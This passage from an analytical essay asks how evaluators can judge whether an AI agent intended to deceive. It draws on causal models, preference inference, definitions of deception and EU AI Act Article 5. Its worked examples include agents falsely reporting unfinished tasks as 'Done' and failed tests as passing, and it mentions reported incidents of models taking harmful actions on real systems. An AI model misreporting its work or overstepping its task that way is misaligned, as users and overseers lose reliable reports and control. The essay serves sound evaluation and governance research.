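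In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin about how Anthropic described such incidents to Congress. According to Calvin, Anthropic sent a letter attributing them to the configuration error and saying they were not evidence of misaligned goals, but later retreated from this position. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

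Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a broader explanation, attributing the incidents, along with the one at the UK AI Security Institute, to poor operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The configuration error explains how Claude could reach real systems, and the alignment issues help explain what it did there. A single causal model could include both, so this was not a conceptual split. But a reader who heard only about the configuration error would have formed a much more favourable view of the model.

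Before a test, developers could publish which alternatives they will count as open to the agent, which would make it harder to pick a convenient causal model afterwards. They could also let an outside evaluator choose the alternatives.

### Assigning blame

For decisions about blame, the balance of harms may be reversed. Suppose wrongly condemning an agent, or the people responsible for it, does 20 units of harm, and wrongly excusing them does 2. Condemnation is then justified only if the weight on "intended" is above 20/22, or about 0.91. With equal weights on the two models, an evaluator should retrain the agent but not accuse anyone of intentional deception.

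The developer may still be to blame for something else. If the company knew that its agent often told users that unfinished tasks were done, and released it anyway, the company was careless whatever the agent intended. Similarly, Starace and colleagues propose setting safeguards for research on deceptive AI according to what the research could lead to, regardless of the researchers' motives, as biologists do with dangerous pathogens. They rate the possible harm on five dimensions, including its severity and whether anyone could undo it, and the worst rating determines the safeguards.

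But a split verdict can't support the accusation that the agent lied to mislead its user. An evaluator can make that accusation only relative to the alternatives that one model includes, and should name those alternatives.

### How to report a split verdict

Statisticians can use a multiverse analysis, which Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed in 2016, to show how much a result depends on the analyst's choices. Someone analysing a survey, for example, has to decide which participants to exclude and how to group their answers, and there may be several reasonable ways to do each. The analyst runs every reasonable combination of choices and publishes all the results.

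An evaluator could do the same with causal models. In the status-report case, one choice is whether to include "Not finished". Another is whether to represent lateness as a separate variable or put the penalty for it directly into the equation for the agent's utility. These two choices give four models.

| | Lateness is a separate variable | The cost of lateness is in the utility equation |
|---|---|---|
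| "Not finished" included | Belief intended | Belief intended |
| "Not finished" left out | Belief not intended | Belief not intended |

This verdict depends only on whether a model includes "Not finished", not on how it treats lateness. Knowing that is more useful than knowing that two of the four models imply intention. A count can also mislead. If an evaluator built one two-option model and ten versions of the three-option model that differed only in how they measured lateness, about 91% of the models would imply that the agent intended the belief, even though there was no new evidence. The share of models that support a verdict is therefore not the probability that the verdict is true.

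Machine learning researchers study a related problem called predictive multiplicity, in which models that are about equally accurate overall make different predictions about the same person, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. In 2020, Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun proposed two measures of it, both of which compare a baseline model with its competitors. Ambiguity is the share of cases in which at least one competitor disagrees with the baseline, and discrepancy is the largest share of cases in which any single competitor does.

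Suppose an evaluator applies three modelling approaches to the same 40 misleading reports, with the first as the baseline. The second disagrees with the baseline on 4 reports and the third on 6, including 2 of those 4, so 4 + 6 − 2 = 8 verdicts are in dispute. The ambiguity is 8/40, or 20%, and the discrepancy is 6/40, or 15%. The other 32 verdicts are the same under all three approaches. The comparison with machine learning is limited, because a lender can eventually find out who repaid a loan, while a conceptual dispute about intention has no such outcome to check against.

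An evaluator can also describe incidents without giving a yes-or-no verdict. In its June progress report, METR (2026) plots incidents on two scales, one for how deceptive the agent was and one for how far it knowingly went beyond what its user wanted. These scales allow for differences of degree, but someone still has to interpret what the agent believed to decide what it did knowingly.

For the status report, an evaluator might publish this entry: "The agent said 'Done' when the task was unfinished. If we compare this with an honest report, the agent said it to make the user believe the task was done. If we compare it with the other false report, the agent said it to be on time. We expect the agent to do the same again, and we recommend retraining." A regulator could act on this entry without settling whether the agent intended to deceive, and a critic could see which comparison to challenge.

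Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Publishing the models behind a verdict would make the judgment less opaque, but companies may not allow evaluators to publish the evidence too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns the speed of AI research and not deception, reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR published a table describing what it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where evidence is missing, but they cannot use that evidence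 to build a rival model.

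## Which further principles could settle the verdict?

Evaluators can publish a split verdict, but a regulator may want a single answer, which would require a principle beyond the agreed requirements for an apt model. We can test each candidate principle on four disputes from earlier sections. In the status-report case, the models differ on whether the agent could have admitted failure. In the code-reviewer case, they differ on what counts as the reviewer believing something. In the third case, the two normality rankings give different answers about whether a habitual lie causes a false belief. In the fourth, a coding agent reports that its tests pass when they failed, and it may have lied or overlooked the failure. Only this last dispute is about facts, so we should distrust any principle that would settle it without new evidence.

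### Choosing the model by its purpose

McDonald treats aptness as relative to an aim as well as to a situation. This suggests choosing the model to suit the purpose of the inquiry. An evaluator who wants to make the agent's status reports honest needs the three-option model, because it includes an honest report. In that model, the agent intended the false belief. A designer who only wants to know why the agent never adds notes on formatting can use the two-option model.

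In the code-reviewer case, a company that wants to keep faulty changes out of its program cares about approvals, so the behavioural model works well for it. If the company also asks its reviewers to vouch for the program to customers, it cares what they think and needs a separate variable for that. Similarly, someone deciding who is accountable for a false belief would rank reports by duty, while someone predicting the agent's next report needs neither ranking because the choice doesn't affect the prediction.

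The purpose of an evaluation can affect only how much evidence the evaluator should demand before acting, not whether the coding agent had noticed the failed tests.

This principle lets people pick whichever purpose gives the verdict they want. A developer could say that it was only interested in formatting, adopt the two-option model, and conclude that the agent intended no false belief. To prevent this, whoever asks the question has to set the purpose. If a regulator asks whether users can rely on the agent's reports, the developer can't answer a question about formatting instead.

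### Proportional causes

A cause is proportional to its effect if it is sufficient for the effect and includes no unnecessary detail. McDonald traces the idea to Stephen Yablo. In the status-report case, the user believed that the task was done because the agent reported that it was, not because the report was one word long. "The agent sent a false report" is therefore a more proportional cause of the belief than "the agent sent the single word 'Done'".

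McDonald considers two ways to turn this into a rule for models. The strict version requires the values of a cause to correspond one-to-one to the values of its effect, which is extremely hard to satisfy with more than two variables. The three-option model fails it because two of the reports lead to the same belief. The weaker version requires only that, for each value of the cause, switching to some other value would change the effect. The three-option model passes, since switching between either false report and "Not finished" changes the belief.

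We could satisfy the strict version by merging the two false reports into one value. A false report would then be worth 1 and an honest one 0. Guaranteeing the belief would make an honest report worth 1 too, so the agent intended the belief. But this model can't represent punctuality, because the merged value covers both a prompt report and a late one. Under proportionality, we would therefore use one set of variables to explain the belief and another to explain the delay.

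Proportionality also doesn't establish that the agent could have been honest. A defender of the two-option model can reply that no available report would have changed the belief, so the report did not cause it and there is no proportional cause to look for. In the code-reviewer case, every variable has two values and every equation maps them one-to-one, so both models satisfy proportionality. Nor can proportionality decide between the two normality rankings, since they use the same variables, and it has no bearing on what the coding agent noticed.

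### Is the simplest account of an agent's goals the right one?

Another option is to prefer the simplest account of what the agent believed and wanted. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) finds no serious foundation for thinking that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and asks whether choosing by simplicity leads to good decisions. It also quotes Sterkenburg's opposing view that statistical learning theory can justify a preference for simplicity without assuming that the truth is simple.

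Goals raise a special difficulty, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, set out for people. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. A pair fits an agent with policy π if

p(R) = π

The observer must infer both R and p from π alone. Many pairs fit π, even if the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation. The table applies their argument to the status report, using invented numbers.

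| What the agent wants | "Done" | "Done, minor notes" | "Not finished" | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false belief and a prompt report | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | Picks the highest value |
| The exact opposite | −1 | −0.9 | 0 | Picks the lowest value |
| To send "Done" | 1 | 0 | 0 | Picks the highest value |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | Sends "Done" regardless |

All four accounts predict "Done", but only the first implies that the agent intended the false belief. In the second and fourth, the other reports are already at least as good as "Done", so the agent intended nothing under Ward and colleagues' 2024 definition. In the third, guaranteeing the false belief leaves the honest report's value at 0, so the belief was not part of the agent's reason for reporting "Done".

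Even if we guaranteed the belief and watched what the agent did, we could not rule out the odd accounts. If the agent then switched to "Not finished", someone could revise the third account so that the agent wants to do whatever it does in each situation, and the fourth so that it does those things without wanting anything.

Simplicity does not exclude such accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair of goals and planner by the length of the shortest program that produces a description of it. Any pair that fits the policy must contain enough information to generate it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The third and fourth accounts consist of the policy plus a few simple instructions, so they are among the simplest. The second account reverses both the goals and the planner of the first, which takes only two minus signs, so it is about as simple as the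 first.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these can't come from observation alone. People can interpret each other because they share such assumptions.

Critics can dispute the claim that the realistic account is more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture, supported by the amount of detail in human biases. But a very complex account may still be the simplest way to generate very complex behaviour. The argument may also imply that simplicity is useless in physics, which few people accept, since one could describe the history of the universe with a "law" that merely lists everything that happens.

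These replies may justify preferring the first account to the third and fourth, but not to the second, which is just as simple and reverses every goal. The comparison with physics is also less reassuring than it looks, because a verdict about intention depends on how an agent's behaviour divides into goals and planning. Someone who only wants to predict the agent can ignore that division.

A record of what the training rewarded, treated earlier as evidence of an agent's desires, could support the first account over the second. But this assumes that trained agents tend to want what their training rewarded. This normative assumption is reasonable, and evaluators who use it should state it explicitly.

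*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem from an agent's goals to its whole model of the world, which behaviour also only partly identifies. It examines which actions an AI might take given this uncertainty, rather than choosing one model. This approach suits an evaluator who wants to prevent harm, but it doesn't determine whether the AI intended to deceive.

Simplicity gives mixed results in our other disputes. The two-option model has fewer reports, but the three-option model gives a simpler explanation of why an agent would become honest once someone guaranteed the belief. The behavioural model of the code reviewer has fewer variables, but leaving out the reviewer's opinion isn't evidence that the reviewer has no opinion. The simplest choice about the normality rankings is to use neither, in which case the false report caused the belief.

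Simplicity is most useful for the report that the tests pass, provided there are many such reports. If honest mistakes are as likely to hide a pass as a failure, ten independent mistakes would all favour the agent only once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times. A single cause therefore explains ten favourable errors much better than coincidence does. That cause might be a wish to mislead or a faulty habit of reading logs, and a tester would still need to find out which.

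### Who should fix the model, and when?

An outside evaluator could fix the rules before a test, just as medical researchers register in advance which outcomes a trial will measure. For our four disputes, the evaluator might publish these rules:

- The agent's alternatives are all the messages its interface accepts, grouped by their effects.
- A person believes something if they would say so when asked.
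- Models contain no normality ordering.
- Two named follow-up tests decide whether a false report was a lie or a mistake.

Under these rules, an agent that sent "Done" in free text intended the false belief that its report caused. The coding agent did not intend to change the reviewer's opinion. The follow-up tests determine how to classify the false report about the tests.

Every dispute now has one answer, but an evaluator who defined belief by behaviour would have reached the opposite verdict on the code reviewer. Setting the rules in advance stops people from choosing a verdict afterwards, though it doesn't show that the rules are correct.

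The developer could also exploit rules that it knows in advance, for example by giving the agent the two-button form that makes the two-option model accurate. The evaluator should therefore control the interface as well. A general rule about alternatives is safer than a list of them, because agents find options that few testers would think to list, such as organising an attack on Hugging Face with 700 other agents.

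Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that we should judge an agent's intent using whatever model it used to form its strategy, which would leave the evaluator less to decide. Some agents have no such model. They learn by trial and error which action earns the most reward in each situation, then look up that action. For these agents, Ashton and Franklin would use the training environment instead.

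This principle handles the status-report case well. If the agent sometimes sent "Not finished" during training and received less reward for it, that report belongs among its alternatives, even if the agent never sends it now. An agent could no longer avoid a verdict of deception by lying every time. In the code-reviewer case, the training record helps only if reviewers' approvals sometimes differed from their opinions. An outside evaluator would also need access to the training environment, which a developer may refuse.

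Ashton and Franklin also discuss a test from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff that seems to need no alternatives. An agent intends an effect if it would consider its action a failure without that effect. If the user had not believed the report "Done", the agent would have got 0 instead of 1, so its action would have failed. But the test covers only effects of the action. A defender of the two-option model can therefore shift the dispute from intention to causation by arguing that the report did not cause the belief, since the user would have held it after either message.

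### Can we define deception without intention?

If intention causes so much trouble, we could leave it out. The survey *AI Deception* counts a signal as deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. The receiver's action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain.
2. The action is a rational response to what the receiver believes.
3. That belief conflicts with what the signaller believes.

The survey uses three observable marks to tell deception from accidental errors. The signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the signaller, it recurs in similar contexts, and it makes a real difference to what the receiver believes and does. Testers can check the third mark by experiment.

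Such an experiment requires comparing "Done" with another message. Replacing it with "Not finished" changes what the user believes, but replacing it with "Done, minor notes" does not. The dispute over the status report therefore remains, even without any mention of intention.

Normality orderings matter more under this definition. If we rank reports by frequency, a habitual lie does not count as a cause of the false belief, so there is no deception, whatever the agent's aims. In the code-reviewer case, the false report changed the reviewer's opinion, but that opinion did not lead to the approval that benefited the agent. Whether this was deception depends, again, on whether the approval itself shows what the reviewer believed.

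Thormann objects that behavioural definitions do not reliably distinguish deception from error. In one example, Mary thinks it is Tuesday because her phone shows the wrong date. John makes fun of her, so she shows him the phone, and he comes to believe it is Tuesday too. His false belief serves her goal of not being laughed at, but she did not deceive him because she was mistaken herself. Similarly, a language model that has learned from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji might cite one of those forums to convince a user.

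Thormann raises this objection against proposals by Christian Tarsney and Leonard Dung, while noting that neither offers a full definition of deception. Tarsney counts a statement as deceptive if it tends to move people away from what they would believe if they had all the relevant information and time to think. Dung counts a system as capable of deception if it causes false beliefs because they serve its goals.

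The survey's definition correctly excludes Mary's case, because she shares John's belief and the third condition therefore fails. But that condition depends on the signaller's beliefs, which a behavioural definition was supposed to avoid relying on. The survey's three marks are more vulnerable to counterexamples. A coding agent that reliably overlooked failed tests whenever doing so benefited it could show all three while believing every report it sent.

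### Does Thormann's proposal avoid the choice of model?

Thormann's alternative uses generalised beliefs and desires, the simplified kind described earlier. Even a thermostat has them in a very limited form, since its measured temperature and its target can vary separately. An AI strategically deceives someone if

1. its behaviour causes them to believe something false,
2. it has the generalised belief that this is false,
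3. its behaviour results from a generalised desire that they believe it, together with a generalised belief that the behaviour will make them do so.

The second condition excludes a coding agent that overlooked its failed tests. To find out whether an agent meets the third, Thormann suggests checking whether a language model, as it finishes a deceptive answer, internally represents someone else acquiring a false belief. Researchers would then disrupt that representation and see whether the model became worse at deceiving. Other studies have found that language models represent what characters in a story believe, but it is still unclear whether such representations cause deception.

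The proposal also gives some support to the separate-belief model of the code reviewer. A reviewer who approves complete checklists despite doubts resembles the animals that always flee at a warning call. We can infer little from this routine about whether the reviewer thinks the tests pass. However, Thormann lets us use ordinary beliefs when the target is human, so someone who defines human belief by behaviour could still disagree.

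In the status-report case, testers could check for the desire without giving the agent an honest option by having it report to a user who distrusts one-word reports, as in the earlier example. "Done" would then be worth 0 and "Done, minor notes" 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so an agent that wanted the false belief would accept the delay.

But the first condition requires the report to cause the belief, which it does not do in the two-option model. Thormann would call behaviour that meets only the other two conditions attempted deception. Even the third condition is disputable, because "results from" is a causal phrase. If the agent could choose only between two false reports, its desire to be on time was enough to make it send "Done".

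So the proposal turns one part of the dispute into a question of fact, namely whether the agent wants its users to believe false things. That part probably matters most for safety. An AI with such a desire can adapt its lies to its audience, and Thormann argues that this makes it more likely to succeed than one that produces falsehoods by reflex. Whether a particular report deceived anyone still depends on the causal model.

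### "The objective, or the effect"

The European Union's AI Act has also moved towards effects. Ashton and Franklin describe a draft of Article 5 that prohibited subliminal techniques used in order to materially distort people's behaviour in a harmful way. The adopted article also covers deceptive techniques, and applies if materially distorting behaviour is "the objective, or the effect". A regulator can therefore act without proving that anyone intended the distortion. But the article still refers to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", and lawyers could argue about whether "purposefully" applies to both adjectives.

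An effect on behaviour is a difference from what someone would otherwise have done, so a regulator still needs a comparison. Suppose the status-reporting agent reports "Done" and the user closes an unfinished job. The report changed what the user did compared with an honest report, but not compared with the other false report. The purpose of the law favours the honest comparison, because a rule against deceptive techniques would be pointless if a company could defend one deception by pointing to another.

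The code-reviewer case is easier. The reviewer approved a change they would have rejected after an honest report, so the false report affected their behaviour whatever they thought about the tests. An honest mistake, in which the agent overlooked the failure, would have had the same effect, but it would be hard to call that a deceptive technique.

Article 5 would not cover most of these cases anyway, because the distortion must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so. According to Starace and colleagues, the Act exempts research and development before a system reaches the market, and the Commission's guidelines confirm that systems built solely to research deceptive stimuli fall outside the Act's scope.

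The table shows how far each proposal gets with the four disputes.

| Proposal | Status report | Code reviewer | Normality rankings | Report that the tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose by purpose | Intended, if the aim is honest reports | Depends on whether approvals or opinions matter | Duty, if the aim is accountability | No help |
| Proportional causes | Assumes honesty was possible | No help | No help | No help |
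| Simplest account | Points both ways | Favours the behavioural model | Favours using neither | Helps over many reports |
| Outside evaluator fixes the rules | One answer, set by the rules | One answer, set by the rules | One answer, set by the rules | Follow-up tests decide |
| Training environment | Intended, if honesty earned less | Helps if opinions and approvals came apart | No help | Little help with a single report |
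| Definition in *AI Deception* | Still needs a comparison | Depends on what belief is | Ranking matters more | Excludes errors by asking about belief |
| Thormann's definition | Shows what the agent wants, not what the report caused | Favours a separate belief | Ranking still matters | Excludes errors |
| Article 5 | Still needs a comparison | Effect is enough for distortion | Ranking could matter | Error is probably not a deceptive technique |

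### Would the verdict describe the AI or the evaluator?

If an evaluator's purpose selects the model, "the AI intended it" seems to be partly about what the evaluator cares about. Two evaluators with the same evidence could give opposite verdicts without either being mistaken. The same worry came up earlier for causation. McDonald allows that rules of thumb may be good enough for causal explanation, which is partly a practical matter, but thinks it is too early to give up on stricter principles for causation itself.

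Some people would accept the objection and see no harm in it. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong argues that when we say an agent has certain preferences, we are adopting an interpretation for some purpose, not stating a fact about the world. The interpretation feels like a fact because people instinctively interpret one another in the same way. According to Armstrong, a superintelligent AI without that instinct could predict human behaviour perfectly, conclude that humans are fully rational, and not be wrong.

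A commenter called Veedrac replies by comparing preferences to temperature. The number we assign to a temperature depends on the scale, and a scale could even give colder things higher numbers, but some things really are hotter than others. Similarly, the arbitrary choices in a model of someone's preferences do not show that the preferences themselves are arbitrary.

The temperature analogy fits part of the status-report case. Everyone agrees that the agent chose "Done" over "Not finished" to create the false belief, and over "Done, minor notes" to be on time. These comparisons don't depend on who is asking, just as whether one thing is hotter than another doesn't. But Celsius and Fahrenheit readings agree once converted, while "intended" and "not intended" conflict until the evaluator says which alternative "Done" is being compared with. Veedrac's reply therefore supports a verdict that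 names its alternatives better than it supports a plain yes or no.

Philosophers who define beliefs and desires by what best explains an agent's behaviour have a different reply. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Dennett's view that anything whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". This definition involves an interpreter, but whether the predictions succeed doesn't depend on what the interpreter wants. The reply is a good one when the rival accounts predict different behaviour, as they do when a coding agent may have lied or made a mistake. But the two models of the status report can make the same predictions, so predictive success gives an interpreter no reason to prefer either.

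How serious the objection is depends on what the verdict is for. People choosing safeguards can accept a verdict that reflects their purpose, since they are open about wanting to prevent harm. But someone accused of releasing an AI that lies could fairly complain if the accusation depended on the accuser's interests.

A public rule, fixed in advance and applied to every developer, would answer much of that complaint. The verdict would still depend partly on the rule, just as a speeding verdict depends partly on the speed limit, but it would not be a statement about the person applying the rule.
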